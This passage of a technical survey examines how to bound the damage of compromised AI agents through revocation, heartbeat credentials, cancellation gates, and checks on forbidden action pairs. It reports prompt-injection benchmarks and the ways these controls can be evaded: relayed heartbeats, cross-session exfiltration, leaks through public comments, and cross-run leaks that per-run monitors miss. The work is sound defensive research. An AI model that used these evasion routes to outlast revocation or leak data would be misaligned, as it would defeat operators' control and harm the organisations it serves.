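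The rate *r* has to be a limit that the enforcement point imposes, not an average from normal operation, because an attacker can make the agent work faster. It also has to include every agent that acts on the compromised agent's authority. If the agent starts ten others and all eleven make two calls a second, the combined rate is 22 a second and the same delays allow nearly 14,000 calls. A single rate limit for the agent and all its descendants would prevent this, just as a shared tally prevents siblings from together exceeding a budget.

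No design can guarantee a short detection delay, because an attacker can try to look normal, but traps sometimes help. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a swarm of agents attacked a gateway that offered them a canary, a fake credential whose use gives the attacker away. The system revoked three agents' access when they first used the canary, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it, and denied all 58 of their later requests. At two calls a second, an agent could make 118 calls in 59 seconds, not counting anything it did before it saw the canary. An attacker who recognised the canary would not trigger the alarm.

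The traps also caught an innocent agent. It already had the correct key but found the fake one, chose that instead, and lost its access. False alarms like this make operators reluctant to revoke access on weak evidence, which lengthens the detection delay. Khan and Syed propose temporary restrictions, a milder response that operators could use at a lower level of suspicion because it is easier to undo.

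An expiry time limits the total even if nobody notices the compromise. If a token has *L* seconds left and the agent cannot renew it, then N ≤ r × L + m. At two calls a second, a one-hour token allows 7,200 calls and a five-minute token allows 600. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an informational internet draft that expired in September 2026, applies the same idea to delegation by requiring a child's credential to expire no later than its parent's. But if the system automatically renews tokens for any agent that still looks healthy, a compromised agent will get new ones and the expiry time will no longer limit the total.

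### Which other agents lose their permissions?

If an operator withdraws B's permission to read a file, B may already have passed that permission on to D. In 1976, Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade described a relational database that dealt with this problem. Its users could grant a permission together with the right to grant it to others, and the database recorded the time of each grant. When someone revoked a grant, the database also removed the later grants that had depended on it, leaving permissions as if the revoked grant had never happened.

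The times of the grants matter when an agent has more than one source for a permission. Suppose A lets B read a supplier file at 9:00, B lets D read it at 9:10, and an agent in sales independently lets B read it at 9:20. If A then revokes its grant, B can still read the file through the sales agent's grant, but D can't, because A was B's only source for the permission at 9:10.

Ronald Fagin found a mistake in this scheme in 1978. The database kept at most one grant of each type between any two users, so if A granted B the same permission twice, one of the grants could go unrecorded. Fagin gave an example in which a user lost a permission they should have kept. He corrected the scheme by recording every grant, and proved the new version worked.

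Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, revisit the question for AI agents that work for several organisations. They treat agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows, or edges, between them. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, or root. If reach(G) is the set of agents that the roots can reach in graph *G*, then revoking edge *e* should remove authority from exactly

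T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

that is, from the agents that were reachable before and are not reachable afterwards. These are the agents for which every path from a root used *e*. The proof follows directly from the definition. If some path to an agent avoids *e*, the path survives and so does the agent's authority. If every path uses *e*, removing *e* breaks all of them.

This rule ignores when permissions were granted, so it has a different result in the supplier example. B is still reachable through sales, and its delegation to D is still in place, so D can still read the file. The rule suits an organisation that wants to avoid interrupting shared agents, but it is less cautious than the 1976 rule because D keeps a permission that nobody reconsidered after its original basis disappeared.

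Some simpler systems revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation, wrongly including agents that other people have independently authorised, while others stop at the boundary of one organisation and miss agents beyond it. Liu and colleagues compared both approaches with VERA using records from LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time, while revoking the whole subtree cut it off every time. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking the subtree gave exactly the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so in 49.0%. These percentages depend on workflows that the researchers built, with 25 combinations of workflow and input repeated 20 times each.

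A program that revokes several delegations at once has to remove them all before recalculating which agents are still reachable. If it instead works out a separate list of agents to cut off for each revocation and combines the lists, it can miss some. Suppose A and B have both delegated to C. Revoking either delegation alone leaves C with the other, so both lists are empty and the program cuts off nobody, even though C has lost both sources of authority. In 39,991 groups of revocations on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

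VERA's rule for a single edge protects legitimate work when one delegator withdraws its delegation, because an agent with a second source of authority can continue. But if an attacker controls B, B should not continue, even with a second source of authority. The operator should remove every delegation into B at once. Any agents below B that have independent authority can then keep working.

VERA also lets a service check the result without asking a central authority. The service receives a signed list of all the agents that had authority, divided into those that keep it and those that lose it. Each agent that keeps its authority must have a valid path from a root. For each agent that loses it, the service receives a signed list of all the delegations the agent had accepted, and any still valid must come from another agent in the losing group. No path from a root can then enter that group,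 so the division must be correct. With 2,000 agents, checking the signatures took 464 milliseconds, but a service does this when a revocation arrives, not at every call.

The check covers only revocations that the service has received. Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations to other software. They suggest allowing for v × (TTL + δ) operations by agents with outdated authority, where *v* is the rate of these operations, TTL is the lifetime of the stored permission and δ is the delivery delay. This is the middle part of the bound above, with TTL in place of *h*.

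### Revocations that never arrive

An enforcement point can check that permissions narrowed at each hand-off by reading the tokens it receives. Delivering a revocation is harder because, as *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) points out, a server needs some other way to find out whether one exists.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the delivery of a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, a sender queues it, a receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, the gateways in front of the tools start to enforce it, and the forbidden effects stop. Many systems report success after the third or fourth stage. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on VERA.

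To see what this can hide, the researchers set up eight gateways and two receivers, with each receiver passing revocations to four of the gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the next 225 calls still took effect. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The proportion is close to half because half the gateways were cut off, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

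Reports from the early stages of a revocation can't establish that it is complete. Suppose two revocations look identical through the first four stages, but then every gateway enforces the first, while one gateway misses the second and lets a call through. A program that checks only those four stages must give the same verdict on both, so it will either call the second complete or fail to certify the first. It also needs evidence from the gateways and from the places where the effects would show up.

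In another experiment, researchers revoked an agent's authority partway through ten file and database tasks. When every gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, none of which had any effect. When the revocation reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases.

A second delivery route for revocations reduces the risk but can require more messages. In simulations of 1,000 gateways where a fifth of the revocations went missing, gateways with a repair route accepted an average of 0.9 outdated calls each, compared with 50.5 for gateways that regularly consulted a central log. When half of the revocations went missing, the repair route needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the researchers' limit of 8.1, while the log needed six.

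No protocol can notify a permanently unreachable gateway that an agent's permissions have been withdrawn. A system that permits every call until it receives a revocation notice therefore has no upper limit on t_revoke or on the number of actions a compromised agent can take.

### Heartbeats and leases

The solution is to make each permission lapse unless it is renewed. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases for computers that keep copies of shared files. A lease gives the holder certain rights for a fixed term. If the holder crashes or loses its connection, everyone else can wait for the lease to run out.

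*Certificate Revocation Paradigms* describes related schemes for digital certificates. In Silvio Micali's scheme, the issuer starts with a random number, repeatedly applies a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and puts the last result in the certificate. Each day the issuer publishes one more number from the series, working backward, and anyone can verify it by applying the function. To revoke the certificate, the issuer stops publishing the numbers.

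One advantage of short expiry times is that they work even when nobody revokes anything. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined web certificates that remained valid after the domain names they covered had expired, and found that owners and issuers almost never revoked them. In the rare cases where someone did, revocation shortened the certificate's remaining life by a median of 82 days, or 92%.

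In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) applies the idea to chains of agents. Each parent agent signs a message, the heartbeat, at regular intervals. A child must include a recent heartbeat whenever it uses its credentials. The service receiving the request checks the signatures using a stored copy of the parent's public key and checks the heartbeat's age using its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. When an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the child's credentials soon become useless.

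Let Δh be the time between heartbeats, W_max the greatest age that the service accepts, and ε the largest difference between the two clocks. Deochake proves that a child can continue for at most

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

after the parent's revocation. Take a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30. Time divides into numbered periods of 10 seconds, and the service accepts a heartbeat from up to three periods ago. If the parent stops just after sending a heartbeat at second 100, which begins period 10, the service will accept that heartbeat until the end of period 13, at second 140. The child therefore has 40 seconds. If the service's clock is one second slow, it has 41. At two calls a second that allows 82 calls, and the limit holds even if the network fails completely.

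In one test, five agents kept calling tools after Deochake killed their coordinator. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more, within the theoretical limit of 20 seconds. When Deochake told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on, all ten of its attempts after the window closed failed.

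The proof covers one parent and one child, and longer chains are less certain. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds, inside the 20-second limit. In another test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, which Deochake counts as a pass although the limit was 8. Measurement error might explain the extra 0.16 seconds, but a chain may also need a longer limit than a single parent and child. In the published algorithm, a parent needs only its own key and the current time to produce a heartbeat. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain could therefore keep signing heartbeats for its children after its own parent had stopped sending them, unless other software prevented it.

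Revoking just one child is also difficult. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling under the attacker's control could pass it on to the revoked child. Reliably cutting off one compromised child would require a separate heartbeat for each child, or a list of revoked agents that the service checks.

Deochake acknowledges that an attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accordingly credits the design with cascading revocation only if its assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

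### Actions already in flight

The last term in the bound, *m*, covers actions that have already passed their final check when the revocation takes effect. A stop command may not halt these actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six widely used agent frameworks, using small programs without a language model so any failure had to come from the framework.

None of the six frameworks reliably stopped a tool's action when an operator cancelled the run. In all five that use Python, a tool running on a separate thread still completed its action after the run was reported as cancelled. In the sixth, written in JavaScript, this happened with ordinary asynchronous code too. Three of the Python frameworks stopped the same action cleanly when it ran as asynchronous code, so whether cancelling works can depend on how the tool's code runs, which the operator never sees.

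Requests for human approval had a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks can pause before a sensitive action, but in all five, another action scheduled alongside it ran during the pause, before the operator could reject the plan. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions run during a pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran, and none of the 331 that could run in parallel but belonged to later steps did. In LangGraph, the number of actions that can run during a pause is therefore the number scheduled in a single step.

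Language models sometimes plan a sensitive action alongside a harmless one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs on tasks Khan wrote for the purpose. In live tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through. On a more natural benchmark of customer-service conversations, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through just before it affects the outside world. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a cancellation. In tests, it blocked every violation Khan had found and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan used automated tools to prove that the gate's decision rules have the required properties, then compared the rules with the code over 12 million operations and found no differences. The guarantee depends on every action going through the gate, and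 the gate can't recall an action it has already released.

Some of an agent's work can remain pending for hours or days. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator successfully cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has exited, but none of these steps covers the queue. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

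Zhu and Wang define root-scoped quiescence as the state in which one source of authority is finished. First, a central ledger retires the authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and records every message already on its way. Each provider then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any further action relying on the retired authority. Actions can still get through between these two steps, but each must have a signed receipt. Finally, a checker confirms that every fence is in place and that every message has reached a recorded end.

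The proof rules out each possible route to a new action. Any new action would have to pass through a registered provider, whose fence rejects it. A forgotten message can't cause a new action, because the checker matches every message sent with exactly one outcome. If any evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes the verdict to success.

Work that has a second, independent source of authority can continue, but only after a new authorization decision that excludes the retired source. If D were doing a translation for the finance department and finance withdrew its authority, D could finish the job on behalf of sales only if the system explicitly approved that. VERA, by contrast, would let D's authority continue automatically as long as the path through sales remained.

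Zhu and Wang's test suite used no real outside providers, and all 17 outcomes matched their predictions. A late action got through in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that retired the authority without installing fences. The late action failed in all four runs that tested fences, including two with a restart or an outdated process. Their guarantee gives the operator a reliable way to know that *m* has reached zero, but it doesn't limit how long the shutdown takes or how many actions occur before the fences are up. It also requires a complete list of the providers and channels that the agent can use.

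### How often should the system check?

Checking more often reduces the number of actions after revocation but may slow the agents down, though usually only slightly. Patil measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds for the proxy to check a call on a single machine. A check across continents might take 150 milliseconds, the value Deochake used in network simulations. In Deochake's tests with a real language model, the model took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds per call, so even a distant check before every call would add little to the total time.

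Outages are a bigger concern. If every call needs approval from a central service and the service fails for five minutes, all the agents stop for five minutes. With a 30-second heartbeat, they can work for up to 30 seconds more, which is enough to cover a brief interruption. Letting agents continue without approval until the service returns would avoid the stoppage but remove the bound. An attacker who could disrupt the service could then prevent revocation.

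Tolerating a few lost heartbeats also gives a revoked agent more time to act. In Deochake's simulation, with one heartbeat in ten lost, services wrongly refused 1.11% of legitimate requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old. Accepting them up to 30 seconds old reduced this to 0.15%, but gave a revoked agent 20 more seconds. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced it further, to 0.01%, but an agent that holds heartbeats for the next 30 seconds can keep using them after its parent has stopped.

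Frequent checks have limited benefit. For the agent with 1,274 possible actions, shortening the heartbeat from 30 seconds to 10 would prevent at most 40 of them, while detecting the compromise one minute sooner would prevent 120. Checking before every call is still worthwhile for payments and deletions, where a single action can do serious damage, but it can't stop payments made before the alarm. Only a limit that applies from the start, such as C's $5,000 or a cap on payments per hour, can bound those.

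Patil's low tier could also have a limit. With an hourly check on tools that read public data, an agent making two calls a second could make at most 7,200 calls after revocation, instead of an unlimited number. A ten-minute outage would interrupt only the agents whose check fell due during it.

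## What harm can an agent do with permissions it rightly holds?

An agent with a small scope and a short heartbeat interval can still do harm by using its permissions for the wrong purpose. In the invoice example, an attacker who takes over coordinator A can read all 400 invoices and email them to a competitor. An enforcement point that checks each request separately will approve every step.

### The confused deputy

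Programs misused their permissions long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

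In Hardy's account, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in SYSX, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

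*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for an AI agent. Let R be the set of pairs (subject, resource) in which the subject may access the resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource on a user's behalf and

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

An employee who can't open the salary database might learn everyone's pay by asking an agent that can open it. One agent can exploit another in the same way. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question whether the source of an instruction has the authority to give it.

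Checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's would stop the salary request, but it would not stop A from emailing invoices to a competitor, because the finance manager is allowed to read invoices and send email. Muruaga calls this a confused deputy "at the level of action composition". Hardy's remedy doesn't help either, because it relies on the program to use each capability for its intended purpose, which a compromised agent won't do.

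### Lists of forbidden combinations

In Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain, each scope lists prohibited pairs of action types. The enforcement point records the types of action that have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a pair. Once A has read a confidential invoice, it can't send an external email for the rest of the session. The history covers the whole delegation chain, so A can't avoid the rule by having B read the invoice.

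The order of the two actions doesn't matter, so an agent that first sends a harmless email can't read confidential data afterwards, even though the email could not have contained any.

An attacker can sometimes avoid every pair of action types the policy lists by adding a step. In one of Muruaga's tests, the agent reads a file, writes the contents somewhere else and then sends them through an internal channel. To catch such attacks, the policy can also list ordered sequences of three or more action types. The enforcement point refuses an action that would complete a listed sequence, even if unrelated actions came between its steps.

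The Composition Soundness theorem gives conditions under which the pairs are sufficient. If, for every prohibited outcome, X contains at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires, then no sequence of actions that the enforcement point admits can produce a prohibited outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an admitted sequence produced a prohibited outcome, such as a leaked invoice. The leak requires a pair in X, so actions of both types must have occurred, one before the other. When the enforcement point checked the later action, the history already contained the earlier type, so it must have refused the later action. This contradicts the assumption that it admitted every action in the sequence. The proof for ordered sequences is the same, except that the refused action is the one that would complete the sequence.

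The theorem applies only to outcomes that require a specific pair of actions. If A could leak an invoice by either emailing it or posting it on a website, neither "read and email" nor "read and post" is a required pair, and a list containing only the first would not prevent the leak. The policy writer must either group both channels into one action type or treat them as separate outcomes and list a pair for each. The theorem guarantees that the software enforces the list, but people still have to identify every route by which a leak could happen.

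The proof also relies on Muruaga's rule that the enforcement point checks requests one at a time. If B asks to read an invoice just as A asks to send an email, and the software compares both with an empty history, both will pass.

A legitimate task can also weaken the list X. If the finance manager declares before the session that the task includes both reading invoices and emailing suppliers, the software removes that pair from X, which would then no longer stop A from emailing an invoice to a competitor. A declared task cannot remove an ordered sequence.

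Finally, the history resets each session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, and only this one succeeded.

### Tests that assume the model is compromised

A prompt injection test usually measures both whether the model obeys the attacker and whether anything stops it afterwards. Muruaga tested only the second by supplying the attacker's tool call directly, so the model's resistance did not affect the result.

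Muruaga took records of sessions already under way from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and tested whether the software would allow the attacker's next call. Without the checks, all 1,054 attacks counted as successes. With the complete list, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

In a second benchmark, AgentDojo, a live model carries out ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat settings. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call just after the model's first legitimate call in 609 combinations of task and attack.

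| Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks | Main reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% | prohibited pairs and sequences |
| Destruction (such as deleting files) | 38.6% | 4.0% | declared task |
| Manipulation (such as false calendar entries) | 90.5% | 12.1% | declared task |

The "declared task" check is separate from the list of pairs. Whoever starts the session specifies which resources and types of action the task needs, and the software refuses everything else. This check fails when the attack uses the same type of action as the task. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded despite the checks, 14 succeeded this way, including 12 that created calendar events. The other four were able to delete files because the list did not contain the pair "read and delete".

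These results are good evidence that a short list can stop known attacks. In each setting, Muruaga needed between three and nine pairs and at most eight sequences. But Muruaga wrote the lists for the settings the benchmarks cover, so the 0% figures don't measure how often an organisation would forget a pair. Attacks can also get through when the software misclassifies a tool. On a third benchmark, 60 of 400 attacks succeeded because the software classified data-export tools as data-writing tools.

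The checks also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks the model completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could give approval. When the software refused all such actions, the share fell by 18.8 points in banking and 4.0 in travel. Progent, another system that restricts agents' tools, also stopped all the attacks in Muruaga's comparison when it used handwritten policies, and the model completed about as many tasks as it did with the checks.

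### Harm in a single action

A list of combinations can't stop an attack that needs only one action. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that cause harm directly instead of stealing data, and 60.4% of them still succeeded with the complete list in place. In the invoice example, a compromised C could pay the attacker. Making payments is C's job, so the harm depends on the account number and the amount.

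Common software for building agents does not, by default, check the values an agent puts in a tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none compares the values in each call with a fixed policy before carrying it out, unless a developer adds that check. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

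Mellafe Zuvic's program ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. It also checks payments against a maximum amount and refuses calls to any tool the policy does not mention. It blocked all 48 altered calls in a fixed test, and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a language model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. During development, Mellafe Zuvic found that an earlier version allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the maximum did not catch.

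The verified accounts must come from a source that no model can influence. If C added accounts to the list based on B's summary, an attacker who controlled D could get an account added through a false translation. ScopeGate's maximum also applies to each payment, not to the total.

### When outsiders can see a permitted destination

Information can be harder to check than an account number, because a permitted message can contain almost anything. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that narrows permissions at each hand-off. For every transfer of data, the monitor checks who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the labels on the data and the destination. It also confirms that every permission higher in the chain is still active. It does not read the data or measure how much there is.

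Their Proposition 1 applies to any monitor that decides on these grounds alone. If a destination is both authorised and visible to outsiders, the monitor permits some sequence of actions that sends secret content there.

For example, suppose an agent has permission to post review comments on a public code repository, and the monitor permits a harmless one. If the comment's text instead contained details of an undisclosed security flaw, but the agent, purpose, operation, labels and destination stayed the same, the monitor would receive the same information. It would therefore have to permit that comment too, and anyone could then read about the flaw.

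This proof assumes that the secret can travel under the same labels as the harmless text. That is true if the agent chooses the labels itself, as it could in the researchers' adversarial tests, or if the policy allows data with the secret's label to go to that destination. If trusted software labelled the flaw as secret and the policy barred that label from public comments, the monitor would receive different labels for the two texts and could refuse the secret one. The proposition is stated for "arbitrary secret content", but it covers less than that when labels are reliable. Labels are hard to keep reliable when a language model rewrites the data, though, and the prototype assumes that they survive.

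Limiting comment length would reduce how much an agent could leak, but even a very short comment can hold a password.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared several defences against 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. They also tried each defence on five legitimate actions.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
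| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Tracking of data labels | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing content | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three leaks under DelegateGuard went through the public review comment. The content scan prevented every leak, but it also blocked information that the agent was supposed to send to the user or to an internal record. Its task was easier than a real scanner's, because it only had to find a marker that the researchers had placed in the secret.

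A simple list of allowed destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in this test. In ten other attacks, an agent tried either to act after its task had ended or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. The list permitted all ten, while DelegateGuard refused them all.

In a longer test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could revise its plan after a refusal. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in nine, all through the review comment, and the agents still completed all 45 workflows that contained no attack. In three further workflows with publicly visible destinations, 84 attacks produced 36 leaks. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, there were no leaks.

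Adding one unnecessary external destination to the initial permissions allowed 30 of 45 attacks to succeed, with no change to the monitor. At destinations that outsiders can see, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining permission checks with a content monitor and explicit rules on what may be released. Internal messages would then avoid most of the content monitor's false alarms.

### Leaks that a single run can't reveal

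Even a monitor that reads every message can miss a leak. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on both Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless on its own, but someone who knows the pattern can work out from a Thursday offer that there is an interview.

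The assistant breaks the rule that two runs with the same task and the same authorised information must disclose the same things. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A single run can't differ from itself, so it obeys the rule when taken alone, and any alarm about it would be false.

This result depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Another of their theorems is more informative about real agents, whose behaviour is partly random. For any single message, there could be a safe agent and a leaky agent that both sometimes send it, so the monitor can't tell from the message alone which kind it is watching.

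In an experiment, nine language models judged the actions in such a pair of runs one at a time and approved almost all of them. The same models identified the problem when given both runs together. None of the six safeguards the researchers surveyed compares runs.

Some failures that involve several disclosures are easier to catch. A live agent exceeded its user's consent in 22 of 60 runs by combining disclosures that were each acceptable. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the task made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combined disclosures prevented all of these failures.

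For the scheduling assistant, an operator could compare runs or accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message after the assistant has read the reasons for appointments. Showing the assistant only which times are free would be simpler, because it can't leak reasons it hasn't seen.

### Checking both the call and the output

Patil's SentinelAgent checks both an agent's calls and its outputs. Property 6 requires every call to match a list of permitted operations, which the system derives from the agent's scope. Property 7 requires the type of every output to be on a second list. In Patil's example, an agent that retrieves records for a benefits claim tries to send data to an outside address, and the first check blocks the call. The agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, and the second check blocks the profile because the task allows only record data,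 summaries and counts.

Patil tested the checks on DelegationBench, a set of 516 scenarios including 150 attacks. The check on calls caught 86.7% of the attacks by itself, and the check on outputs caught 13.3%. Together they caught every attack and blocked no legitimate scenarios. The 13.3% looks low because it covers only the 20 attacks that pair a permitted call with a bad output, and the output check should also have caught the 20 that pair a forbidden call with a bad output.

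The 100% result is weak evidence about other attacks, because Patil built both the benchmark and the defence and designed each attack category so that at least one of SentinelAgent's checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges this and says a benchmark built by outside attackers would be stronger evidence. In a separate test of seven other strategies, such as altering the address in a call, the system blocked all 45 attacks.

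An attack passes both checks if it uses a permitted call and returns a permitted type of output. Patil's example is a benefits eligibility decision based on biased reasoning. D's false translation is another example.

Only the size of the permission itself firmly limits this kind of harm. Even if the enforcement point checks combinations, account numbers and output types, C's worst case is still $5,000, because C can send a genuine supplier $5,000 that it isn't owed. The checks are still useful because the finance manager is more likely to recover money from a supplier than from a thief.

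## How does an error spread through what other agents read?

The limits described so far govern what an agent does with its own permissions, but D's false translation can cost $5,000 without any agent exceeding its permissions. The loss could be the same even if D had no permissions and B pasted the foreign text into its request. Revoking D's token a minute after it replies wouldn't prevent the loss either, because B would already have the translation. How far the error spreads depends on how many agents read D's output and how readily they rely on it.

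### A simple model of spread

Let *k* be the number of agents that read each output, and let *q* be the probability that a reader adopts an error in it, meaning that the reader's own output then relies on the error. Each affected agent affects on average

R = k × q

others. The expected number of affected agents after *m* further levels of reading, counting the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … + Rᵐ.

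Suppose each output has three readers and each reader adopts the error half the time, so R = 1.5. A check that catches 60% of errors before the next agent can rely on them cuts *q* from 0.5 to 0.2 and R from 1.5 to 0.6.

| Level | Mean number affected, no checks | Mean number affected, with checks | Most that could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.36 | 9 |
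| 3 | 3.38 | 0.22 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.13 | 81 |
| Total | 13.2 | 2.3 | 121 |

If R is below 1, the expected total stays under 1/(1 − R), which is 2.5 here, no matter how many levels there are. If R is above 1, the total keeps growing as long as there are more readers. A check must catch more than a third of errors to bring R from 1.5 to below 1. But if an attacker words the error so well that 95% of readers adopt it, R starts at 2.85, and the check that catches 60% of errors lowers it only to 1.14.

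In a chain, each output has one reader, so R cannot exceed 1. But if *q* is close to 1, the error still reaches nearly every agent further down the chain.

### Why an average is not a limit

The figure of 13 agents is an average over many errors. In one case out of eight, all three of the first readers reject the error and it stops there. In other cases it affects far more than 13 agents, and in the model it can affect all 121. Checks make that outcome much rarer, but they don't change the maximum, which is shown in the last column of the table. A containment bound has to use that maximum or else cap what those 121 agents can do.

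An average supports a weaker guarantee. If the expected total is 2.5, an error can affect 25 or more agents at most 10% of the time, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 2.5. But this guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of *q*, and an attacker can change *q*.

The formula assumes that readers decide independently, but agents that run the same language model may not. In the extreme case, all the agents judge each falsehood the same way, so half of all falsehoods convince no agent and the other half convince every agent. Each agent still adopts half the errors it reads, but the mean number of agents affected is now (1 + 121)/2 = 61. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a similar pattern among large models, which reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed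 more independent. If that pattern is general, better models could make the independence assumption less accurate.

The formula also leaves out shared memory. If D writes its translation to a file that the whole department uses, *k* becomes the number of agents that ever open the file, including those that start work long after D has shut down.

In a loop, an agent that rejects an error can encounter it again. If *q* is 0.5 and each decision is independent, three encounters raise the chance of adoption to 87.5%. But in a small group with loops, an error soon runs out of new agents to affect, so the formula can predict more cases than there are agents.

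### How readily do agents adopt a false claim?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, developed a model that allows for loops. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent *i* relies on a particular falsehood in round *t*. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The adoption rate β plays the part of *q*, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood in a given round. The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the agents it reads persuades it.

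When few agents are affected, the model predicts that their number will grow if β × ρ > δ. ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, a measure of how strongly agents' outputs feed back to them through other agents. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4.

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each team structure. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 when all agents read one another to 0.92 in a one-way chain. δ never exceeded 0.025, meaning that agents seldom dropped the codeword after picking it up.

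The growth condition can miss errors that spread through a one-way chain. The chain has no feedback, so its ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, yet 92% of its agents ended up with the codeword. An error cannot keep circulating without feedback, but it can reach all five agents in a single pass down the chain. Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a guarantee.

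The next experiment used a more realistic falsehood, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. It was placed in one agent's standing instructions, in teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. The notice affected every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer or quality tester, but these agents did not reliably stop it. Agents usually give standing instructions more weight than messages, so the experiment shows how readily an error spreads once it is in a team, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

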